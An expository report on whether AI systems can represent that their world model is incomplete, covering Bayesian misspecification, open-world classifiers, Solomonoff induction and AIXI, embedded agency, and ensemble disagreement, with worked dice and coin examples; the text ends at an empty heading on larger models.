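# Whether AI systems can represent that their whole model of the world may be incomplete

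## What it means for an AI's model of the world to be incomplete

An AI system's model of the world is whatever inside the system connects what it has observed with what it expects. In a weather program, the model is a set of equations. In an image classifier, it is millions of learned numbers that turn a photograph into a probability for each label. Every such model leaves something out, because nobody can write down or collect data on everything that might affect an outcome. A system may favour the wrong answer among those it considers, or the right answer may not be among them. Statistics has good tools for the first problem. The second is harder, because a system that divides all its confidence among the answers it has will put all of it in false ones. Statisticians, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have studied whether a system can register that the right answer might be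 missing without already having it.

### Hypotheses and Bayes' rule

The usual theory of learning from evidence starts from a list. The hypothesis space is the full set of possible explanations to which a system gives any probability. It may be short (the die is fair, the die favours six) or infinite (every possible set of frequencies for the six faces). Each hypothesis has a prior, which is its probability before the evidence comes in, and a likelihood, which is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence observed. Bayes' rule combines them, here in the form that Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use for a learning system:

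P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / P(D)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of hypothesis h given the data D. The right side is the prior times the likelihood, divided by P(D), which is the sum of that product over every hypothesis in the space. Dividing by this sum makes the posteriors add up to one.

In Bayesian updating, evidence can shift probability among the listed hypotheses but never to one outside the list. Suppose two hypotheses have equal priors, and the evidence has a probability of one in a million under the first and one in a billion under the second. The first ends up with a posterior probability of about 99.9%, the same as if the likelihoods had been 0.5 and 0.0005, because only their ratio affects the result.

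Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, defines a model as misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data, and as correctly specified otherwise. In machine learning, the correctly specified case is called "realizable". More data reduces the effect of a badly chosen prior but generally does not fix misspecification. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states that the error from misspecification remains even with infinite data and perfectly stable training.

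### Closed and open worlds

The closed-world assumption is that the list is complete. Someone makes this assumption when they find no noon train on a timetable and conclude that there isn't one. Under the open-world assumption, an item's absence from the list leaves the question open.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes how a classifier's model of the world can be incomplete. Training a classifier on cats and dogs implicitly assumes that no other classes exist. In an open world, an unlimited number of other classes exist, and they can appear once the classifier is in use.

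A closed-world assumption often comes from the form of a system's output rather than from anyone's decision. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes a vision system that his group at Oregon State University trained to sort stream insects into 54 groups. Stream samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, but training had divided all possible images among the 54 groups, so the system had to classify a picture of a leaf as an insect. The group tried rejecting low-confidence predictions. With the threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, the system still rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects as novel and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects as familiar. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of recognition in open worlds, summarizes the problem as "uncertain is not unknown", meaning that a classifier may be confident about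 an input that belongs to none of its categories.

### Four things a forecaster of dice may lack

Suppose an agent (a program that observes and acts) must assign a probability to each face of a die before every roll. Its hypothesis space contains every fixed bias, meaning any six frequencies that add up to one, with each roll independent of the others.

Even if the agent is certain that the die is fair, it cannot predict the next roll. It can only assign each face a probability of one sixth, and data from past rolls will not improve that prediction. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself.

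More often the agent does not know the bias and must learn it. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with data. In the mid-nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded the results. *Wolf's Dice*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Bayes' rule to the results for the white die. It showed a six 3,932 times, where a fair die would give about 3,333 with a standard deviation of about 53. If the die is fair, the probability of the full tally is 6.3 × 10⁻⁷⁰. If it has some unknown bias, with all biases equally probable beforehand, the probability is 3.7 × 10⁻²⁰. Both numbers are tiny because so many tallies are possible. Starting from even odds between the two hypotheses, the probability that the die is fair drops to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵⁰.

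A single forecast does not show whether its uncertainty comes from randomness or from not knowing the odds. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, someone certain that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias both give heads a probability of one half. The difference shows only in how far the next few tosses shift each forecast.

Now suppose someone hides a magnet under the table and switches it on for every second roll, forcing a six. On the other rolls the die is fair. No fixed bias describes this, so the true hypothesis is missing from the agent's hypothesis space. In the long run seven rolls in twelve show a six, about 58%, and the agent's estimate settles on that figure. After a thousand rolls, the standard deviation of the estimate is down to about 1.6 percentage points. Jewson reports that this is the general pattern for misspecified models. Under standard conditions,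 the posterior concentrates around the hypothesis in the space that is closest to the truth. By its own measure the agent has little left to learn, yet it forecasts a six at 58% on every roll, while the real probability alternates between 100% and one in six.

The agent attributes whatever it cannot explain to randomness in the die. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gaps in current measures of epistemic uncertainty, describes the same effect in curve-fitting, where a bias in the estimated average inflates the estimated noise. If the agent is given a variable for the magnet, half of the rolls become perfectly predictable. For this sort of reason, Hüllermeier and Waegeman hold that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting of the problem.

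With the magnet, every roll still shows one of six faces, but a die can also produce an outcome that is not on the list. *The Gamble of Norway's King Olaf II for the Island of Hising* (The Historian's Hut, 2020) quotes the medieval Icelandic writer Snorri Sturluson's account of such a throw. The kings of Norway and Sweden cast dice for a disputed district. The Swedish king threw two sixes, Olaf of Norway matched him, and the Swedish king threw two sixes again. Olaf then threw a six with one die, while the other split in two and showed a six and a one, for a total of thirteen. Every hypothesis about a pair of six-sided dice gives thirteen a probability of zero, so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero, which is undefined. A programmer has to decide separately how the software handles this, such as by halting, dropping the throw or rounding it to a legal one.

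A model can also lack a variable, such as which die is on the table. Suppose a cheat replaces Wolf's die with a fair one after the 20,000 rolls, and the agent keeps adding new rolls to the old ones. After a thousand more rolls, its estimate of the chance of a six has fallen only from 19.7% to about 19.5%, while the correct figure is 16.7%. The large record that made the agent accurate about the old die now keeps its estimate too high.

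The model represents randomness and doubt about the bias, with a rule for handling each, but it doesn't represent the magnet, the split or the swap. The standard vocabulary tends to obscure this difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count a badly chosen hypothesis space as a source of epistemic uncertainty because it is also a lack of knowledge, but they add that the usual analysis assumes the space is correct, so this part of the uncertainty "is simply ignored". According to *Position*, existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty leave it out as well.

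One reply is that modern neural networks are flexible enough to approximate any pattern. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree that with so large a hypothesis space, the uncertainty about whether the space is right essentially disappears, but only if one takes the other assumptions about the problem for granted. In the die example, a flexible model that took the earlier rolls as input could learn the magnet's rhythm, but its flexibility would not add a seventh outcome or guarantee that the die stays the same tomorrow.

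### The possible, the known, the modelled and the task

Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, describes four nested regions. The largest contains everything that is possible and presumably has no bound. The second contains what the designer knows about, the third contains what the system's features and categories can represent, and the smallest contains what the task needs. In a narrow system, the third region shrinks to match the smallest. For example, a classifier learns the features that separate its training classes and little else.

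The die agent is narrow in this sense. Its model covers the randomness of the next roll and the die's unknown bias. The magnet, the split and the swap are in the ring between the modelled and the known, because the designer left them out even though any designer has heard of magnets, breakages and cheats. If the designer had never heard of magnetism, the magnet would be in the outermost region. A person can supply what is in the ring, if the system asks or someone thinks to check, but not what no one has thought of. The drawing's innermost region is also only the designer's idea of what the task needs, and that idea can be wrong, as it is here, since forecasting these rolls requires accounting for the magnet.

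Dietterich draws the modelled region as nearly filling the known one for large language models and other foundation models, which developers train on very broad data, but cautions that the learned knowledge may be unreliable. A model may also be able to represent a possibility without using it in a prediction. For example, a language model trained on a lot of text about magnets and crooked gamblers can represent a hidden magnet. When someone asks it to forecast a die, however, it may assign probability only to fixed biases, which leaves the magnet inside its modelled region but outside the hypothesis space it is using.

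Writers use the phrases "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" differently. For Dietterich, known unknowns are the uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, such as the die's bias, and unknown unknowns are whatever its models do not capture. Valdenegro-Toro uses "known unknowns" for a model's awareness that there may be classes beyond those it was trained on. In that sense, the phrase fits an agent that allows for a seventh outcome without being able to name it, which is close to the ability this report examines.

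### Three requirements

A system represents the incompleteness of its model, in a sense worth having, if it meets three requirements:

1. Something in the system's state stands for "the truth is outside my model", and not for one more listed alternative.
2. That part of the state responds to evidence of incompleteness.
3. It changes what the system does.

An example in the physicist E. T. Jaynes's textbook on probability shows why the wording about listed alternatives is needed. In the section *Multiple hypothesis testing*, a robot inspects a box of manufactured parts under two hypotheses, that a third of them are defective or that a sixth are. To let the robot detect when too many bad parts appear, Jaynes adds the hypothesis that the machine has gone entirely wrong and is turning out 99% defective parts, and gives it odds of about one in a million. This works well for broken machines but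 doesn't help with a faulty gauge that passes bad parts as good. A die agent given a magnet hypothesis would likewise have a bigger model but still no hypothesis for a die that splits. The "garbage" class that engineers sometimes add to a classifier has a similar limitation, and *Learning and the Unknown* judges it insufficient for handling unknown inputs. To meet the requirement, some part of the state would have to rise for the magnet, the split and the swap alike, without identifying any of them, and not rise during an ordinary run of luck. "None of the above" is the obvious candidate, though it is hard to say what probability it gives to any particular roll.

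*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) argues that no formal method can account for what a model leaves out. Whatever lies outside the chosen variables and categories does not enter the calculation, so it does not widen the error bars, and any formal device for covering it would be one more choice of variables and categories. The essay recommends habits such as adversarial review instead. Its main illustration is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed regularly and is most confident of its next meal just before it is slaughtered, with no warning in its data. The author discloses that a language model generated the essay's prose.

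That is true of the turkey, but not of the magnet or the split die. The magnet's alternating sixes are visible in the record to anyone who checks the order of the rolls, and the split die is lying on the table. Incompleteness sometimes leaves traces like these, and under the second requirement a system has to respond only when it does. Under the first, the system has to carry some sign that it may have missed something, but it doesn't have to describe what.

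The third requirement is the most practical. An agent that bets on the rolls could lower its stakes, stop betting, examine the die, or ask the person across the table.

Suppose the agent prints "my model may be incomplete" under every forecast. The sentence is true, and on a generous reading it meets the first requirement, although it has no connection with anything that produces the forecast. It completely fails the second and third requirements. The agent prints it before the first roll, after a thousand uneventful rolls and after the die has split, so nobody can learn from it whether the model has failed, and the agent bets the same money with it as without it.

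Slightly better devices either change how the agent bets or respond to evidence, but not both. An agent that holds back a fixed 5% of probability from every forecast bets more cautiously, but it holds back the same 5% before and after the die splits. An alarm that goes off when the die splits responds to the evidence, but if it only writes to a log file nobody opens, the agent places its next bet as usual.

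## Why the truth can lie outside everything a system considers

The magnet and the swap misled the die agent because its hypothesis space contained only fixed biases. An obvious remedy is to include every possible explanation in the space and give each a nonzero starting probability. The true explanation would then be among them, and enough data should make it the most probable. The learning problem would be realizable, and the system would have no incompleteness to represent.

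### A mixture of every computable hypothesis

Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical theory of information in programs, proposed such a space in 1964. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out how it works. All observations become one long sequence of zeros and ones, and the task is to give a probability to the next bit. A hypothesis is any computer program that calculates such a probability from the bits so far. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so they fit in a single infinite list, and each can have a positive weight without the total exceeding one. The mixture gives a sequence x the weighted average of the probabilities that the programs give it:

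ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

Here μ₁(x) is the probability of x under the first program, and w₁ is that program's prior weight. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is ξ(x followed by 1) divided by ξ(x), which amounts to applying Bayes' rule to the whole list of programs. In the best-known version, a program's weight halves with every extra bit of its length, so short programs start with more weight. Programs for the magnet and for a swap of dice after 20,000 rolls are both short. If the coding can represent any whole number, even a throw of thirteen has a positive probability.

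Two theorems support the scheme. First, if any computable process generates the data, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The second theorem assumes nothing about where the data come from. It scores each forecast by its log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a forecast of one half has a loss of one bit. On any sequence of any length, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of program i by at most −log₂ wᵢ. This holds because the mixture is a sum of nonnegative terms, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x), and taking logarithms gives the bound. For a program with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the excess is at most 100 bits.

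AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, adds actions to this scheme. At each step it considers every program that fits its history of actions, observations and rewards, weights the programs by length as above, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

If the world is computable, AIXI's list of hypotheses includes the truth. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that the world is computable and that the computable measures include "essentially any conceivable natural environment". They reason that physics as we know it follows precise rules, and that anyone who can describe a system by precise rules can write a program for it. Sterkenburg answers that this is still an assumption about the world, and a hard one to evaluate. Nature could be uncomputable even if statisticians can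 calculate only what is computable.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that the realizability assumption matters less for prediction than it seems to, because the second theorem shows that AIXI's forecasts do nearly as well as those of any computable rival, even in an uncomputable world. But the theorem covers only forecasts. Without realizability, the agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of hidden quantities and of causes may be wrong. All known proofs that AIXI also acts well assume realizability.

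### Putnam's diagonal argument

Nobody can run the mixture, because it is not itself computable. The reason goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in 1963 attacked Rudolf Carnap's search for a universal formal method of induction. Putnam's argument, in Sterkenburg's simplified form, takes any predictor that a computer can run and builds a sequence that defeats it:

1. Run the predictor on the record so far (at the start, an empty one) and read off its probability for a 1.
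2. If that probability is above one half, write down a 0. Otherwise write down a 1.
3. Add the new bit to the record and go back to step 1.

The predictor never assigns a probability above one half to the bit that comes next, so it has a log loss of at least one bit at every step and never converges on the right answer. Yet the sequence is computable, because the three steps form a program that includes the predictor. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some computable sequence. Since the mixture succeeds on all computable sequences, it cannot be a computable predictor.

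For example, a rule that goes back to Laplace sets the probability that the next bit is 1 at (ones so far + 1) / (bits so far + 2), which is what Bayes' rule yields when all fixed biases are equally probable at the start. Its first forecast is 1/2, so the construction writes a 1. The second is 2/3, so it writes a 0. The next two are 2/4 and 3/5, which produce another 1 and another 0, and the sequence continues as 101010… forever. The predictor's forecasts stay near 1/2 even though the pattern is simple. Adding alternation to its hypothesis space would let it learn this sequence, but the same three steps would then produce a different one that it fails to predict.

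Solomonoff's best-known version admits more programs to avoid this problem, including ones that at some point stop producing output, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 may add up to less than one. This wider class does contain its own mixture. However, Sterkenburg shows that the forecasts derived from that mixture are computable only in the limit. A machine can print a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value, but nothing indicates when it has settled. To get a forecast, someone has to stop the machine. If a program determines when to stop, the machine and that program together are a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it too.

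Defenders usually reply that a computable approximation is good enough. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this reply conflicts with their answer to another objection, that the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. The standard answer is that forecasts made with different languages eventually agree. Computable approximations are not guaranteed to agree in this way, so defenders have to give up one of the two replies. Sterkenburg adds that every computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of language, so the advice to approximate it amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. He makes a similar criticism of recent attempts to explain the success of neural networks by their likeness to Solomonoff induction, because a network, like any other computable learner, works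 only where its built-in assumptions suit the data.

A real predictor may never encounter the sequence that defeats it. Natural processes aren't trying to produce one, but other agents may be. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who maps the route of an unfinished road while the builders look at the map and deliberately build a different route. A trading program would be in much the same position if its rivals had obtained its code.

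### Agents inside the world they model

Unlike AIXI, which exchanges actions and observations with its environment across a fixed boundary, robots and people are part of the world they act in. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "embedded" and argue that realizability fails for them because the world contains the agent and is therefore larger than it. A fully detailed model of the world would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, including the model itself. AIXI has a version of this problem too. It considers only computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

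A description can be much smaller than the thing it describes. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe. But to apply Bayes' rule, the agent would need the probability that this description gives to its observations, and calculating that would mean working out the description's consequences in far more detail than the agent can manage. The agent would therefore have the true hypothesis among those it considers but be unable to calculate how probable it is. Similarly, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but a player who knows the rules may still not find it.

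*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) turns the argument from size into theorems. Its example of a world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which the neighbouring cells determine each cell's next colour. The Game of Life can simulate any computer, so it can also simulate an agent that occupies a finite patch of the grid. The paper proves that such an agent observes only part of a world with infinitely many states and has only finitely many internal states, so it cannot produce some patterns of behaviour. An agent with ten bits of memory has 1,024 internal states. If its input stays constant, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps, so it cannot match a pattern that repeats only every 2,000 steps. More memory raises this limit, but any finite amount leaves some cycles too long for the agent to match.

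A second theorem is that an agent with a particular goal, called interactivity, does worse if it ever stops learning. Such an agent seeks behaviour that is complex on its own but predictable from the agent's past experience. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with an ordinary goal, which might be able to stop learning without doing worse.

Finite memory rules out a complete model of the whole world, but the part that matters for a particular task may still fit. A small computer can easily hold an exact model of a chessboard, or of a die with a magnet under the table. Someone has to judge, though, which part of the world matters for the task.

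### Agents that include themselves in their hypotheses

The problem of self-reference, unlike that of size, has a mathematical solution. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines agents whose hypotheses each describe an entire universe, including the agent itself. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and it learns about itself from evidence, as it does about everything else. If the agent initially gives the true universe a probability above zero, which game theorists call a "grain of truth", its predictions converge to the true probabilities, even when the universe contains other agents that are also learning.

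It is hard to find a hypothesis space that meets the condition, because the true universe contains an agent that reasons about that very space. Two agents that each try to simulate the other will also loop forever. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle, which other researchers introduced in 2015. It is an imaginary machine that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. Where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction, it answers at random. This blocks Putnam's construction. Suppose a program asks the oracle which side of one half the predictor's forecast falls on, so that it can do the opposite. If the forecast is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random. The program's next bit can then be random too, and one half can be the correct forecast. With such an oracle, Meulemans and colleagues construct a space that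 covers all computable universes and also has a grain of truth for universes containing agents of this kind.

In principle, therefore, an agent's hypotheses can include the truth about a world that contains the agent. But no ordinary computer can provide the oracle, and Demski and Garrabrant note that agents built on such an oracle need unlimited processing power. Meulemans and colleagues present their agents as idealized and as a possible gold standard for real ones. A real agent has finite memory, so the limits that Lewandowski and colleagues proved apply to it. Some theorists have instead changed how an agent represents ignorance, as in infra-Bayesianism and in Wyeth and Hutter's work on AIXI.

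### What Bayes' rule does when the truth is missing

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/4 and that it is 3/4, and starts by giving them equal probability. Heads is three times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, so each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by 3. Each tail divides them by 3. After any number of tosses, the odds are 3 to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails.

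An agent watching a fair coin might consider only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/4 or that it is 3/4, and start out thinking them equally likely. After 10,000 tosses, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails has a standard deviation of 100 (the square root of the number of tosses), so 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails would be an ordinary result. That result would give odds of 3¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1, in favour of 3/4. Swapping the numbers of heads and tails would give the same odds in favour of 1/4. In about 96% of such runs, the agent ends up more than 99% sure of one of the two false hypotheses.

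The agent's error comes from its prior, not from the data. The record with 5,050 heads is about 10⁶⁰⁰ times as probable under the fair-coin hypothesis as under the hypothesis the agent favours. If the agent had given a fair coin a prior of even one in a million, it would normally have come to favour that hypothesis within a few hundred tosses.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, analyse the same problem with hypotheses closer to the truth, 0.4 and 0.6. They calculate that the posterior stays between 1% and 99% in 27% of datasets with 1,000 tosses, 9% with 10,000 and fewer than 1% with a million. More data therefore makes the agent more confident in a false hypothesis. When they replace 0.4 with 0.42, which is slightly nearer the truth than 0.6, the posterior eventually favours 0.42. But after 1,000 tosses, about 15% of datasets still give 0.6 a posterior probability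 above 99%.

Yang and Zhu study how evolutionary biologists use Bayes' rule to choose between family trees of species. Posterior probabilities close to 100% are so common that many researchers report only the lower ones. Yet the same data can support conflicting trees under different assumptions about how genes change, and at most one of those trees can be right. Yang and Zhu suggest that wrong models may be a major reason the probabilities are inflated. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in prominent studies in macroeconomics and neuroscience.

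That the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, as it did with the magnet, is a general result due to Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. The measure of closeness is relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and a hypothesis Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y. It equals the average extra log loss per observation from forecasting with Q when P is true. For the fair coin and either of the agent's hypotheses, it is about 0.21 bits per toss. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters, so a very flexible model is not exempt.

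Relative entropy also explains why the certainty becomes so extreme. Each observation raises the log odds in favor of the hypothesis closer to the truth by, on average, the difference between the two hypotheses' relative entropies. Over enough observations, even a tiny difference produces near-certainty, however far both hypotheses are from the truth. When the two are equally far away, as with the coin, the log odds have no average growth, and chance determines which hypothesis is favored.

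Berk also showed that when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not settle on any of them. In an endless run of fair tosses, heads and tails keep overtaking each other in the count, so the agent keeps switching between near certainty that the chance of heads is 3/4 and near certainty that it is 1/4. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study agents that also act on such beliefs, and whose actions may never settle either.

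The loss bound that makes the universal mixture attractive also holds for this agent, but it guarantees much less. The agent's loss never exceeds that of the better of its two hypotheses by more than one bit. But on the record with 5,050 heads, the better hypothesis loses about 12,000 bits, while a forecaster who gave every toss a probability of one half would lose 10,000. The bound allows this because it compares a system only with the hypotheses in its own space.

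Statisticians can make the posterior less extreme. One method that Jewson reviews reduces the influence of the data by raising every likelihood to a power w below one. With w = 0.01, the odds after those 10,000 tosses fall from 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 3, which leaves the agent suitably unsure which of its two hypotheses is better. But if one of them were true, the agent would need a hundred times as much data to learn that. And no value of w gives the fair coin any probability.

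A sharp posterior therefore shows only that one hypothesis fits the data much better than its listed rivals, even if all of them fit terribly. It doesn't show that the model is complete. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, observe that for a Bayesian agent the truth must be "always already partially believed" before the agent can come to know it. They distinguish this agent from the statistician who uses it and can step back to question the model. In the coin example, the statistician can compare the predicted number of heads with the record. If the probability of heads were 3/4, 10,000 tosses should give about 7,500 heads, with a standard deviation of 43, but the record shows 5,050. The agent has both numbers, but Bayes' rule doesn't include a step for comparing them.

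## Disagreement among several models

A system can compare its forecasts with one another even if it never checks them against actual outcomes. If several models give different probabilities for the same event, at most one of them can be right, whatever the outcome. An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, and its users treat disagreement among the members as a sign of uncertainty.

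### Training and combining the members

The members are usually neural networks. A network calculates its answer using many numbers called weights. These start at random values, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but give different answers on other inputs.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed what became the standard method, which is to train five networks separately and average their probabilities. Each network starts from its own random weights and trains on the whole training set in its own random order. Bagging, an older method, instead trains each network on a random resample, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. It gave worse results in the paper's experiments.

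A Bayesian neural network instead applies Bayes' rule to the weights. Each setting θ of the weights is a hypothesis, and the prediction averages over all of them in proportion to their posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, θₘ)

Here x is the input, y the label, D the training data, and θ₁ to θ_M are samples from the posterior. Nobody can calculate the integral exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, and the Laplace approximation places a bell curve around the weights of one trained network. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time. *Position* notes that variational inference and the Laplace approximation often cover only one region of good weights, whereas the members of a deep ensemble may end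 up in several. Since a deep ensemble also averages over M settings of the weights, many researchers treat it as a rough Bayesian neural network.

The two methods differ, however, when none of the hypotheses is true. Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the best-fitting hypothesis, while a deep ensemble keeps its members' weights equal. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues expect ensembles to do better in this situation, as happens in the coin example. Bayes' rule made the agent nearly certain of 1/4 or 3/4, but an equal average of those forecasts is 1/2, which is correct for a fair coin. The average is correct only because the two errors cancel. If the hypotheses were 0.6 and 0.8, every average would be at least 0.6. An average also gives no probability to an outcome that every member rules out, such as a total of thirteen from two dice.

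### Dividing the uncertainty in two

The usual measure of a prediction's uncertainty is its entropy, H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is zero when one label is certain and one bit for a fair coin. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) divides it as follows:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information between label and parameters

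The mutual information is the average amount by which learning the correct weights would reduce uncertainty about the label. It also equals the average relative entropy between each member's prediction and the ensemble's, so it is zero exactly when all members give the same probabilities. Researchers treat the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information, which measures their disagreement, as epistemic uncertainty.

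Suppose an ensemble must decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog:

| Members' probabilities (cat/dog) | Average | Total uncertainty | Members' average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits | 0 |
| Half 90/10, half 10/90 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| All 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

When every model in an ensemble gives two outcomes probabilities of 90% and 10%, the averaged prediction has 0.469 bits of uncertainty, all of which counts as randomness. If half the models reverse those probabilities, each is as confident as before, but the average becomes 50/50 and the total uncertainty rises to one bit. The extra 0.531 bits counts as lack of knowledge. The average would also be 50/50 if every model gave 50/50, so the individual predictions are needed to distinguish the two cases.

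### When all the members are wrong together

The definition of mutual information assumes that one of the settings is right. Disagreement therefore measures doubt about which setting is right, but not doubt about whether any of them is.

In the coin example, disagreement can fall while forecast error rises. Before the first toss, the agent's two hypotheses disagree by 0.19 bits, and its averaged forecast of 1/2 is exactly right. After 10,000 tosses with 5,050 heads, nearly all the weight is on 3/4 and the disagreement is practically zero, but the expected log loss of each forecast is now 0.21 bits higher than it would be with the true probability.

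Suppose five networks with the same design learn the same 54 labels from the stream-insect photographs that Dietterich's group used. When shown a curled brown leaf, all five assign 90% probability to the same caddisfly, because the only curled brown things in the training photographs were caddisflies. The disagreement is zero, and the remaining 10% counts as randomness, as though the leaf might be a different insect. Training a hundred more networks in the same way would probably not help, since they would share the photographs, the design and the labels. If the five had disagreed about the insect, that would have been a useful warning.

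Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give an exact account of what disagreement misses. Call a model's excess loss the amount by which its log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Then

average excess loss of the members = (average loss of the members − loss of the ensemble) + excess loss of the ensemble

They call the part in brackets visible. If the ensemble averages log probabilities rather than probabilities, anyone can calculate this part from the members' predictions alone, and it is zero when those predictions all agree. The ensemble's own excess loss, which includes every error that the members share, is invisible because calculating it requires the true probabilities.

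### Tests on unfamiliar data

Disagreement among models can be a useful warning that an input is unfamiliar. Training constrains the members of an ensemble on inputs like the training data, so they tend to agree there, but they may differ on unfamiliar inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. Ensembles with more members made more uncertain predictions for letters, while Monte Carlo dropout remained very confident about some of them. The members agreed most about the letter I, which was outside the label set like every other letter but looks like a 1.

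Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a larger comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They applied 80 distortions, such as blur, to two standard collections of photographs and also tested text and advertising data. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks were enough for most of the gain. Under medium or heavy distortion, a single network with twice as many filters did no better than the ordinary one, so size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage. But every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the data moved further from the training set. When networks trained on digits were given letters, most methods still gave confident answers.

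Both papers mainly scored the averaged prediction, so they are clearer evidence that averaging helps than that disagreement does. More direct evidence comes from language models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers cases where a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question. Asking that model again doesn't expose the error, but a second model may give a different answer just as confidently. The paper finds that disagreement in meaning across a small group of similar-sized models reliably identifies confident errors. This works only where the models make different errors.

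### Doubt that ensembles miss inside the space

Ensembles also miss some of the uncertainty they are supposed to measure. *Position* compares a deep ensemble of ten networks, all trained on one dataset, with a reference group made by training ten networks on each of 20 fresh datasets from the same source. The predictions varied more across the reference group than within the ensemble. Disagreement among networks that share a dataset can show how much the answer depends on the random starting point, but not how much it depends on which examples happened to be in the data. The ensemble's members also largely agreed on the wrong shape for the part of the curve they had failed to learn. They were flexible enough to represent the right shape, but the usual techniques for preventing overfitting had pulled them all towards a simpler curve.

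*Position* recommends treating such estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty and checking for systematic error separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that the estimates can also be far too high, so even the lower bound can fail. In a linear model with more weights than data points, doubling the size of the random starting weights quadruples the variance of the ensemble's predictions on a new input, although the available information is unchanged.

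Young's other example produces the opposite error. A hidden switch sets the chance of a positive label to either 10% or 90%, with equal probability, but only for one kind of input. All the data come from another kind, where labels are always fair coin flips, so they contain no information about the switch. An ensemble that represented this doubt would have half its members at 10% and half at 90%, with a disagreement of 0.531 bits, as in the second row of the table. But each network minimizes its expected log loss by giving the best single forecast, which is 50%. As Young trained ensembles of eight small networks, their disagreement fell from about 0.33 bits to 0.0005 bits, which is practically the third row. Successful training therefore removed the sign of doubt between two known possibilities, one of which was true. More data of the same kind would never reveal the switch's position, but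 a few labels for inputs that the switch affects would.

### Larger models disagree less

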